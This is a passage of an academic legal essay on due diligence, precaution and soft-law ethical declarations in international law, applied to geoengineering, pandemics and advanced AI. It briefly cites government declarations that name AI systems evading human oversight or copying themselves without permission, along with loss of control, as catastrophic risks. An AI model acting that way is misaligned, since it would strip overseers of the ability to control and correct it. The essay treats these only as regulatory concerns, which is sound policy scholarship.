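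Deciding how much care is "reasonable" involves moral argument, because it depends on how bad the harm could be, who would suffer it, whether those people gain anything from the activity, and what everyone would lose without it. Lawyers who agree on the rule can still disagree about all of these.

### The Commission's first report on due diligence

In 2025 the International Law Commission made due diligence a topic of its own and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur. Members debated her first report from 30 June to 7 July 2026, according to the Commission. The report traces the concept from the nineteenth century, reviews the Commission's earlier work and lists questions for later reports, but does not yet propose rules, according to the Commission's *Due diligence in international law*.

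One of those questions is whether due diligence is a separate duty or only a standard for measuring compliance with other duties. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, finds support for both views. In explaining how international law applies to cyberspace, many governments treat due diligence as a separate duty not to let their territory be used to violate other states' rights. Courts in environmental cases mostly treat it as a standard.

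Whether international law covers advanced AI at all could depend on whether due diligence is a free-standing duty or only a standard for judging compliance with other duties. An AI system that disabled hospitals abroad might do no environmental damage, so the duty to prevent environmental harm would not obviously apply. A free-standing duty of due diligence would apply as long as the attack infringed another state's rights. If due diligence is only a standard, a lawyer would first have to find another duty that covers the attack.

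In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) suggested a compromise during the debate that would treat the obligation not to allow harmful activities as the general foundation, the duty of prevention as its environmental version, and due diligence as the test of whether a state has complied. He also warned the Commission against simply extending environmental law to other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of scholars and practitioners, had to abandon its own study of due diligence because it found no method that worked across fields.

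Oyarzábal also wanted a fuller account of what a state "ought to have known". This may be the most important part of the project for new technologies, because private companies do much of the risky work, and a government that never asks about it should not be able to plead ignorance.

### Precaution after Rio

The moderate version of precaution in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration was not legally binding when states adopted it in 1992. States have since written precaution into many treaties, but its effects differ greatly from one treaty to another.

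Under the 1992 climate convention, the parties "should" take precautionary measures, which is closer to guidance than to a command. The 1995 agreement on migratory fish is firmer, and requires states to be more cautious when their information is poor and to set limits on fishing in advance. The 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea goes further and prohibits all dumping except of materials on a short list. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, by contrast, allows but does not require a country to refuse to import a modified organism despite scientific uncertainty. The treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, in force since January 2026, refers to "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate", because its negotiators could not agree on whether precaution was a principle or an approach.

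Governments that prefer the term "precautionary approach" to "precautionary principle" usually want to avoid conceding that precaution is customary law. The United States took this position in the 1990s, when it challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body thought the legal status of precaution unclear in 1998 and declined to settle it, as did a WTO panel on genetically modified crops in 2006. But in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and called precaution an integral part of due diligence.

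The treaties are good evidence that states take precaution seriously, but weaker evidence of a single customary rule, since a permission to refuse imports has little in common with a ban on dumping. The best candidate for a customary rule is the minimal one that uncertainty alone does not excuse inaction. A general rule that developers must prove their technology safe has much less support. Argentina argued for a similar rule in 2010, in a dispute with Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. The International Court of Justice found that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the parties' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

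If precaution is part of due diligence, however, the dispute over whether it is customary law matters much less. A state that ignored a plausible but unproven danger would then breach the duty of prevention, which is settled law.

### What the climate opinions did with ethical principles

Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts gave advisory opinions on states' duties concerning climate change. All three relied on principles with moral content but gave them different legal roles.

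The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used precaution to interpret the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which never mentions precaution. The Convention defines marine pollution to include substances or energy that are "likely to" have harmful effects. In its 2024 opinion, the Tribunal reasoned that a definition covering potential harm already implies precaution, so states must regulate greenhouse gases even without scientific certainty (paragraph 213). It then treated precaution as closely linked to due diligence (paragraph 242).

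In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice had no single text to interpret, since the General Assembly had asked about states' obligations under international law as a whole. In paragraph 136, the Court listed "if necessary, precautionary measures" among the elements of due diligence, along with risk assessment and consulting other states. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary of the opinion, concludes that the precautionary principle "applies in full". This slightly overstates the Court's position. In paragraph 161, the Court called precaution a guiding principle for interpreting and applying the most relevant rules, and it did not decide whether precaution was a customary rule.

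Equity and fairness between generations have the same role in that paragraph. The Court treated equity as part of how states share the burden, and under paragraph 148 a state's duties depend partly on its past and current emissions and its present capabilities. In paragraph 157 it held that states must give due regard to the interests of future generations when they decide how to meet their existing obligations, but it did not give future people rights of their own. It also left the "polluter pays" principle out of its list of guiding principles, which suggests that moral appeal was not enough for inclusion.

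The law of the sea tribunal discussed fairness more briefly. The 1982 convention requires states to act "in accordance with their capabilities", and the tribunal noted in paragraph 229 that this resembles the climate treaties' idea of shared but different responsibilities. The tribunal did not base any duty on the interests of future generations.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest, in an opinion it published in July 2025. It had already held in 2017 that states must act with precaution to protect the rights to life and personal integrity. In the 2025 opinion, it recognised a human right to a healthy climate, which protects a collective interest of present and future generations, and asked states to share the burdens of climate change fairly between generations. Future people are therefore among those the right protects, not just a consideration in applying another duty.

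These principles helped the courts demand more of states. The International Court of Justice called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent", as the law of the sea tribunal had earlier, and the Inter-American Court called for a heightened standard. Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, thinks the International Court of Justice turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful one. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that the Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties alone define their duties. A government therefore cannot escape the customary duty by leaving those treaties.

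But the Court was strict because it considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established" (paragraph 137). A lawyer cannot simply apply the same stringent standard to a danger that half the experts consider fanciful.

### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, continuously and perhaps for centuries. Supporters see it as a way to limit warming while the world cuts its emissions. Sulyok warns that the particles could disrupt the monsoon and damage the ozone layer, and that temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped suddenly. Some methods already seem technically feasible, and one country could use them alone.

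No treaty deals with the technology as a whole. A 1976 convention prohibits modifying the environment for hostile purposes but does not prohibit peaceful uses. The treaties on the ozone layer would be relevant if the particles damaged it. The parties to the biodiversity convention called for restraint in 2010, in a decision that most lawyers regard as non-binding. The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere, which are also non-binding, recommend that anyone attempting large-scale modification act with "prudence and caution". The main binding limit is therefore the customary duty of prevention.

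If a university wants to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon to see how they disperse, its government must first check whether the test could cause significant harm abroad. It almost certainly could not, since aircraft and volcanoes put far more material into the air. In 2015 the International Court of Justice did not require a full assessment of Nicaraguan dredging that posed no significant cross-border risk, and the same reasoning would probably apply to the balloon test. Critics worry that such tests make deployment more likely or weaken the effort to cut emissions. These moral objections are serious, but it is hard to describe either effect as harm that the experiment would cause to another state's environment.

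A government that planned to cool the whole planet by spraying from aircraft would need a full assessment before the first flight, covering rainfall, crops and the ozone layer in every region. It would also have to notify and consult practically every country. However, in the pulp mills case the International Court of Justice left the content of an environmental assessment largely to each state's own law, so the government would decide much of what its own assessment had to cover.

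Ethical principles could make the risk assessment harder to manipulate. Precaution is a reason to include the models that predict a failed monsoon, even if most models do not. Due regard for future generations requires a forecast longer than ten years, because people born a century later might have to keep spraying aerosols or suffer sudden warming if the spraying stopped. The assessment should also explain who would maintain the programme and how they could end it gradually. Equity is a reason to report the effects on each region separately, since a good global average could hide a disaster in the Sahel. All of these requirements fit within a duty to assess the risk properly.

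It is much less clear whether the government may go ahead after a proper assessment. Sulyok describes several ways to read the duty of prevention. On the strictest reading, states may not deploy the technology unless they can rule out cross-border harm with certainty. A more permissive reading allows deployment with safeguards such as transparency and prior assessment. The weakest reading treats harm as a side effect that the state must minimise and repair.

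Sulyok shows that the weakest reading is wrong, because the duty concerns the risk of harm and not just its repair. Her case for the strictest reading is less convincing. She relies partly on a 2007 judgment in which the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent genocide while taking part in it. But genocide is always unlawful, whereas most activities that carry some cross-border risk are not. Requiring certainty would also turn a duty of conduct into a duty of result. The reading with safeguards fits the cases best, but it should not protect a government whose own assessment predicts that its flights will ruin another country's harvests, because that government would be knowingly causing the harm rather than risking it.

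Even this limit depends on what counts as harm. A country might lose a tenth of its rainfall because of the spraying, but a fifth if the planet kept warming without it. The spraying would then harm the country compared with today's climate but help it compared with the future it would otherwise face. The duty of prevention does not specify which comparison judges should make, and moral principles support different answers. Someone who thinks that a state may not injure one people to benefit another will compare the outcome with today's climate, while someone who cares mainly about reducing suffering will compare it with the future without spraying.

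Precaution is no more decisive, because both sides can invoke it. Opponents argue that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to restrain the spraying. Supporters can reply that uncertainty about the side effects is no reason to postpone a measure against catastrophic warming. The wording of Principle 15 fits the supporters' argument rather well, although they would still need to show that cutting emissions could not prevent that warming.

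States could settle these questions by treaty, but as Sulyok explains, a treaty cannot impose obligations on states that have not consented to it. A treaty that allowed its parties to cause serious harm abroad would therefore need the agreement of every country that might be affected. Such agreement seems unlikely. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed further work on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but withdrew the proposal after African states objected.

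### When interpretation becomes law-making

A government that loses an argument about how to interpret a duty may complain that the judges made new law instead of interpreting existing law. The International Court of Justice denied doing this in paragraph 100 of its climate opinion, saying it could only identify existing obligations and could not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". But when some states argued that the duty of prevention covered only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes drifting over a border, the Court answered mainly by quoting its own 1996 statement that states must respect the environment "of areas beyond national control".

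Applying the duty to climate change was a significant step, but a defensible one. Most of the states taking part had accepted that the duty applied, and Ridings observes that the opinion was fairly close to what many of them had written. Nothing in the idea of preventing harm suggests that the harm must be direct. The word "stringent" is harder to defend. Ridings points out that neither the International Court of Justice nor the law of the sea tribunal explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. A later court could therefore give the word almost any meaning.

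The Inter-American Court is more open to the complaint. The right to a healthy environment, which the Court had already recognised, arguably implies a right to a healthy climate. But a narrow majority of its judges also declared that no state may ever cause irreversible damage to the vital balance of the Earth's ecosystem, a prohibition that no treaty contains in those terms.

One rough test of whether an ethical principle is being used to interpret an existing duty is to remove the principle and see whether a duty remains. Without precaution, a government planning to spray particles would still have to assess the risk. Precaution only affects which evidence it must consider, so applying it is interpretation. A ceiling of 1 in 1 million on the chance of mass death fails the test, because that number cannot be derived from the words "appropriate measures". The test will not decide every case,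 but it requires judges to identify the existing duty before they appeal to morality.

### Very unlikely disasters

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so a government cannot dismiss a danger merely because it is improbable. This helps answer the concern that due diligence is too vague to govern a laboratory accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing millions. The concern arises because the duty developed in cases about smoke, rivers and mines, where people knew roughly what could go wrong.

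The standard works fairly well for judging a government's preparations. A court could ask whether the government licensed the laboratory, commissioned an independent assessment, paid for proper containment and had a plan to warn its neighbours. Where states or professional bodies have written technical standards, a court can compare the government's conduct with them. New technologies often have no such standards, so the duty is vaguest for unfamiliar dangers.

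Due diligence is much less helpful in deciding whether anyone should do the experiment. Suppose the government takes every precaution and a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe remains. It has arguably done everything reasonable, unless the only reasonable course was to stop the experiment. A court would have to weigh the benefits of the research against a small chance of catastrophe to reach that conclusion, and existing cases give hardly any guidance on how to do so. Gardiner's restricted version of precaution could help only where a safer method exists.

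Nor can interpretation compensate the victims if a careful state causes a pandemic by accident. For that, states would have to accept strict liability.

### Harm from complex systems

Responsibility in international law usually depends on which state did what. In *International Law for a Fragile World*, Sayapin doubts that this approach works for modern technology, because harm increasingly comes from interactions among code, data, companies and infrastructure that no one fully controls. Trading algorithms, for example, have caused sudden market crashes that no one intended. Such harm may be formally attributable to someone, but its link to any actual decision is weak.

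Due diligence removes part of this difficulty, because a claimant need only show that the state failed to supervise those who might cause an accident, not that the state itself caused it. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to private companies' emissions, and held that a state can be responsible for not taking the regulatory measures needed to limit them. A government that let a company release a dangerous AI system without any safety review could be responsible for that omission, even if nobody could explain why the system failed.

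Compensation is harder, because the claimant must connect the failure to a particular loss. In paragraph 108 of the climate opinion, the Court acknowledged that causation and the division of responsibility may be complex, and left these questions to future cases. But it kept the usual requirement of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. If a country suffered a drought after geoengineering, its government would have to show that the drought was not just natural variation in the weather. With only a few years of data, that could be impossible even if the geoengineering had caused the drought.

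Duties that apply before harm occurs are easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a government published an assessment or notified its neighbours. More states may also be able to complain. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is owed to the international community as a whole. A state would then not have to suffer harm itself before objecting, although it would still need a court with jurisdiction. If judges extended this reasoning to engineered viruses or advanced AI, they would remove one of the main obstacles to acting before a disaster.

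Sayapin wants to go further and make due diligence a continuous duty to anticipate risk, with mandatory assessments of high-impact AI and shared oversight of dangerous biological research. Judges could derive some of this from existing duties, since a state that never looks for dangers can hardly claim to have been diligent, but they could not create an international inspectorate through interpretation. Governments also do not accept a general duty to monitor everything. In 2021 a UN expert group on cybersecurity said that states should take feasible steps against harmful activity they know about, but did not expect them to monitor all of it.

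## Ethical declarations and their legal effect

Judges can use ethics to interpret a duty only if states already have that duty, and for a new technology states often don't. Governments that are unwilling to sign a treaty may still agree on ethical principles and adopt them as a declaration or recommendation. Such a text is soft law, which is not legally binding, but some of its principles can become binding if courts, treaty negotiators or parliaments later use them.

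### Who writes the texts

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005. A standing committee of independent experts wrote the first draft, government experts revised it, and the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted it by acclamation.

UNESCO used much the same procedure for its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) calls the first such global agreement. It did so again in 2025 for neurotechnology (devices that record or alter activity in the nervous system). Each time, a temporary group of 24 experts prepared a draft, and governments then negotiated the wording.

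The OECD involved companies in its 2019 AI recommendation from the start. About 50 people worked on it, from governments, universities, civil society and firms including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The member governments then adopted it through the OECD's Council, and several non-members also signed up. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in 2024.

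Whether UNESCO calls a text a recommendation or a declaration matters legally. Under its constitution, members must submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and report on the action they take. A government that never submits UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to those authorities therefore breaks a rule, even though disregarding the principles in it does not. The constitution attaches no such duties to declarations, such as the one on bioethics. The OECD treats its own recommendations as political commitments.

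These texts were mostly not written with catastrophes in mind. In 2005 states agreed only that appropriate assessment and management of risks in the life sciences "should be promoted". The neurotechnology text is mainly about mental privacy and protecting people such as children and employees. The AI texts come closer to addressing catastrophes. UNESCO's text provides that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and that a human should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

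UNESCO's text also lacks the support of the United States, which has the leading AI companies. The country was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but in 2025 gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Four routes into law

A declaration can serve as evidence of customary international law, but the declarations on AI are poor evidence because the governments that adopted them chose a non-binding form. A court would look especially closely at what is done by the few countries that host the companies building the most capable AI systems.

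Judges can also use a declaration to interpret a treaty. In 2014, in a case that Australia brought against Japan over Antarctic whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that recommendations of the International Whaling Commission could help interpret the whaling convention if the parties had adopted them by consensus. It gave much less weight to resolutions that Japan had not supported.

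For advanced AI, interpretation is probably the most useful route, because states already have a duty of due diligence. If that duty covers harm from an AI system that nobody can shut down, the victims' government could point out that the government responsible for supervising the developer had endorsed the OECD's principle about overriding dangerous systems. The supervising government would then struggle to argue that the precaution was unknown.

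States sometimes turn a declaration into a treaty. The UN General Assembly declared a set of legal principles for outer space in 1963, and most of them were in a binding treaty four years later. States also adopt declarations when they cannot agree on a treaty. In 2001 they began work on a convention against cloning human beings, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration, which many of them voted against, and no treaty followed. Nobody can tell from a declaration's text whether it will lead to a treaty, because that depends on whether governments still want one.

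Finally, parliaments can write the principles into national law, which requires no international agreement. Ethical principles on AI have had most of their legal effect this way so far.

### The Commission's work on non-binding agreements

The International Law Commission has been studying non-binding agreements since 2023. Santalova, who assisted the Russian member at the Commission's 2026 session, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions there. These define a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law.

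A declaration that governments sign at a summit fits this definition fairly well. A UNESCO recommendation fits less easily, because an organ of UNESCO adopts it by vote, and a state that voted against it arguably has not agreed to it. A promise by a company falls outside the definition.

Under the draft conclusions, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. An express statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question. The Commission chose "normally" because other clauses, such as one on settling disputes in court, may suggest that the participants did intend to be bound. A government that signs an AI declaration containing such a statement is therefore unlikely to have entered into a treaty.

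The government's other risks are less clear. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects, and the special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau of France, stressed that a non-binding agreement may still produce some. Members of the Commission discussed its use in interpretation, in forming custom and as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position that others have relied on. The Commission has not yet confirmed any of these effects, and Forteau will propose conclusions on them in his next report.

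Santalova reports that during the debate Louis Savadogo, a member from Burkina Faso, cited two codes of conduct against piracy that are expressly non-binding except for a single provision, which in one case concerns consultations. Forteau had written that a binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but he promised to address such exceptions in the commentary. States could take the same approach to AI by keeping a long list of ethical principles voluntary and accepting one binding duty, to warn other governments when a developer on their territory loses control of a dangerous system.

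### From ethics guidelines to European law

Burri (2022), in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the norms on AI mostly bypassed international law. In the usual account, states agree on international law first and then apply it at home. With AI, engineers, researchers, campaigners and companies wrote ethical principles, particularly from 2015 onwards. The European Commission then appointed a group of experts, who published guidelines for "trustworthy" AI in 2019, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding regulation.

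Burri compared the duties in that proposal with the earlier principles. He sorted the duties on developers of high-risk systems into four groups and could trace three of them:

- Developers had to check their training data for bias, which professional bodies and the authors of the Montreal Declaration had already asked for.
- They had to make a system's output interpretable to its users, much as earlier principles on transparency required.
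- They had to make systems accurate, robust and secure against manipulation, a concern that appears in many of the ethical texts.

The remaining group consists of procedures, such as keeping technical records and running a risk management system. Burri found that none of the ethical texts had called for comprehensive risk management.

International organisations acted late. The OECD adopted its principles when the Commission was already preparing its policy, and UNESCO was still discussing its text when the proposal came out. Burri concluded that international law had been "a bystander". He predicted that any later treaty could do little more than repeat a consensus that ethical norms and domestic law had already established.

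His evidence shows that the ethical principles came first and that the legal duties resemble them. The principles therefore probably influenced the duties, but some of the resemblance may have another cause. The Toronto Declaration, one of the texts he cites on bias, is based on international human rights law, so international law may have played a part earlier than he allows. Hopster and Maas also argue that law and values shape each other. In their main historical example, the European Union's data protection regulation redirected the value of privacy when digital markets had put it under pressure. That regulation dates from 2016, so a principle from 2019 that looks purely ethical may owe a good deal to it.

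The process was also selective. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017, covered subjects unrelated to bias, such as the dangers of highly capable systems and of systems that improve themselves. Burri traces no duty in the 2021 proposal to the principles on these dangers. The principles that entered the proposal concerned familiar problems that regulators had tools to address.

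Before adopting the AI Act in 2024, EU legislators added duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which a 2025 code of practice says include loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). They are probably the most important binding rules on catastrophic AI risk. They apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but they create no duties for the American or Chinese government.

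### Binding rules on advanced AI at the end of 2026

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. Someone could use it to kill very large numbers of people, for example by designing a pathogen, or its developers could lose control of a system that then acts against human interests.

International law partly covers the danger that AI will help people make weapons of mass destruction. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons apply regardless of how the weapons are designed. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required every state to ban private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to ban anyone from helping them. A government that knowingly let a company sell such help through a chatbot would struggle to defend its conduct. No treaty in force deals specifically with loss of control over AI, so a lawyer would have to rely on the state's duty of due diligence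 or its duty to protect the right to life.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the only binding treaty devoted to AI in general. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, only the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified it by late October 2026, so it cannot enter into force before 2027.

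Even then it will do little about catastrophes. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. It also excludes systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers a dangerous experiment, since a system that escaped could threaten the right to life.

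Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second. The European Union declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. This is close to what Burri predicted, because European companies will mainly have to follow a law that already binds them.

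Some declarations address the worst dangers. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and mentioned both deliberate misuse and problems of control. In Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments that did not include China gave more detail, referring to systems that might help people make chemical or biological weapons and systems that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. Neither text obliges any government to stop a company from building such a system.

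On 30 November 2026 the British government proposed a simpler principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham urges nations to agree on it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will reach an agreement in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

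Almost any government could accept Burnham's principle, partly because nobody has defined "control". At the 2019 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russia argued that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Such a system might be another AI. If the G20 adopts the principle without settling such questions, its text will resemble the OECD's. A more useful text would specify who must be able to shut down a system, how quickly, and how they must test that ability.

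### Promises by companies

Companies have made more specific promises than most governments. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as one for AI laboratories to agree on. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which reflects how well a model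 predicts text, as the measure.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, is too quick to call this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A rule that developers must show their safeguards to be sufficient would put the burden of proof on them, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden in this way in the pulp mills case. The rule's strength would depend, though, on who decides what is sufficient, and it would be weak if the companies could move the limit themselves. The yardstick is also doubtful for catastrophic risk, because a modest improvement in a model's ability to predict text might come with a large improvement in its ability to design pathogens.

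None of these promises is international law. A state can bind itself by a public statement, as the Court found in 1974 after France announced it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a company has no such power under international law. A company's promises may matter in national courts, for instance if customers or shareholders claim that it misled them, but it can usually withdraw a promise before breaking it. An agreement among rival laboratories to hold back their products might also raise problems under competition law.

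If the leading companies all say that a certain test is feasible and necessary, a government that does not require it will struggle to show due diligence. Regulators could also require every company to comply with the promised thresholds before releasing a model, whether or not it signed the promises.

### Vague words and missing laws

Critics of ethical declarations complain first that the wording is too soft to change anyone's behaviour. The OECD's 2019 text, for example, says developers should be "accountable" but does not mention legal liability. A company could conclude that it meets this standard without doing anything new.

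Vagueness makes agreement easier, and states can add detail later, as the OECD did in 2024. But the principles can stay vague even after they become law. Burri points out that the 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks until these were "judged acceptable", and largely left that judgement to the developers themselves. He thought the regulation would in this way prolong ethical norms and their leniency. This may be tolerable for a biased recruitment tool, since courts can correct the judgement after the first victims complain. It is a poor way to decide on a risk of mass death, which falls on people who never chose the product and may not survive to sue.

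A more serious charge is that governments and companies use ethics to delay regulation, which critics call ethics washing. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists by his count. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In 2019 he reported that, after pressure from other members, the group's guidelines replaced the phrase with "critical concerns". He still thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

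Later events count partly against Metzinger's worry. Two years after the guidelines, the Commission proposed to ban several uses of AI, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The guidelines did not prevent this binding law and may have prepared the way for it. But the Act does not apply to military systems, so autonomous weapons, his other example, remain outside it. Ethical principles seem to have led to law where legislators wanted it anyway, while powerful governments that did not want it could cite the principles as they waited.

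A deadline in the declaration can guard against this. If the G20 adopts a principle of human control in 2027, it could also commit its members to report within a year on the laws that implement the principle, as UNESCO's members must report on recommendations.

### Experts without a mandate

Lawyers in Germany speak of the "ethicalization" of law (*Ethisierung*) when legislators and officials rely on ethical standards, or on committees that apply them, to settle legal questions. A statute might allow a type of research only if an ethics committee approves it. Nobody elected the committee's members, and other citizens may have different moral views.

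*Recht, Moral und Ethik* (Vöneky 2010) examines how much democratic legitimacy the German constitution requires for norms that touch on moral questions. Vöneky, who later proposed human rights as the basis for governing existential risk, concludes that ethics committees are justified, and sometimes required, only under narrow conditions. Although this conclusion is about one country's constitution, the concern about democratic legitimacy applies with more force to international texts, because no world parliament can overrule the experts.

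The usual reply is that experts only write drafts. Governments adopted the UNESCO and OECD texts, and many of those governments answer to voters. The texts are also not binding until a parliament acts, and parliaments can make substantial changes. For instance, the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models were not in the Commission's proposal and were added during the legislative process.

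That reply works better for Europe than for countries that had little part in the drafting. Burri observes that states tend to realise too late that their values are at stake, after private groups have settled the norms. He thinks a text adopted by all countries could remove some of the "Western edges" from AI ethics. UNESCO is better placed to do this than the OECD. Some governments will still object that they never consented to the principles, and human rights limit what states may be asked to do in any such declaration.

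Financial ties are a separate problem, because many leading experts on AI work for the companies that a declaration would restrain, or depend on them for funding. Such experts sat in the OECD's group with officials and academics. Excluding them would deprive the drafters of people who know how the systems work. One proposal is to ask independent experts, company experts and representatives of civil society for separate recommendations. Governments would publish all three sets and explain which parts they had adopted. The public could then see, for example, whether the company experts had asked for a higher threshold for dangerous AI capabilities than the other groups had.

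## Testing an ethical principle against binding law

People who draft ethical principles for dangerous technologies can easily write one that no government could legally follow. Suppose a group of experts recommends that any state may bomb a foreign laboratory whose experiments could end humanity. A moral case can be made for this, since a few deaths might save billions of people. But the UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and an experiment is not an armed attack. Anyone who wants to fill a gap in the law with an ethical principle therefore has to check the principle against the rules that already bind states.

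### Conflicts with existing rules

The first step is to check whether the law has a gap. If a treaty clearly permits an experiment and critics object to that, their principle is a proposal to amend the treaty.

If the law leaves the matter open, the principle must still be consistent with jus cogens, the small group of rules that even a treaty cannot override. In 2022 the International Law Commission listed examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. A principle that allowed police to torture a suspect who may have hidden an engineered virus would fail this test, even if every government approved of it. Most principles about technology will pass, but passing does little to recommend them. Voeneky and Neuman, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, describe the human rights norms in this group as "a rather low standard" for a government's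 legitimacy.

States' obligations under the UN Charter rank below jus cogens but prevail over their obligations under other treaties. The experts could make their principle compatible with the Charter by requiring a state that fears a laboratory to take its evidence to the Security Council. Ordinary treaties and customary rules have no fixed ranking, so when two conflict, lawyers usually prefer the more specific rule or the later one.

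A principle can also conflict with a legal permission, but only if it is presented as law that binds other states. A government breaks no rule by declining to do something a treaty allows, but it contradicts the treaty if it accuses another state of acting unlawfully by doing it.

Principles that restrict what people may do must also respect human rights. Under the main human rights treaties, a government may limit many freedoms, including freedom of expression, if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A limit is lawful if a published rule authorises it clearly enough for people to know what they may not do. It is necessary if it serves a recognised aim, such as protecting life, and no milder measure would work as well. It is proportionate if the protection it gives is worth what people lose.

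### Why consistency is not enough

An ethical principle used to fill a gap in international law must at least not contradict any binding rule, because a state that followed a contradictory principle would break the law. But opposite principles can both pass this test. If no rule governs an experiment, a principle that bans it and one that leaves the decision to scientists may be equally consistent with the law.

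Coherence is a stricter test because it requires the law's rules and purposes to support the principle. Suppose a government proposes the principle that a country whose laboratory causes a pandemic may keep the only vaccine for its own citizens until all of them are safe. No treaty clearly forbids this, but it fits badly with what states have agreed about health and repairing harm.

Peters (2026), in *Viktor Bruns and the Orderly Order*, draws a similar distinction for whole legal systems. A system is consistent if its rules do not contradict each other or if it has ways to resolve contradictions. It is coherent if its rules are also compatible in substance. Her example is a state that defends itself in a way that damages the environment. Deciding whether its environmental duties give way requires a value judgment, and she thinks general principles of law should guide that judgment because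 they express the system's basic values. Since these principles guide the judgment without fully determining it, coherence is a matter of degree, much like Dworkin's idea of fit.

Coherence may also make states more willing to comply. The American lawyer Thomas Franck argued that states feel more pressure to follow a rule when it connects in a principled way to the rest of the law. Peters finds this plausible but points out that nobody has shown it empirically.

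### Voeneky's human rights foundation

The German lawyer Silja Voeneky has worked out the fullest account of how an ethics of catastrophic risk could cohere with existing law. She argues that rules on such risks are legitimate only if they are morally justifiable and cohere with international law, so far as that law reflects ethical values. She thinks human rights meet both conditions. Their moral basis does not depend on adding up benefits, and they already bind states. Courts and bodies such as the UN Human Rights Committee can apply them.

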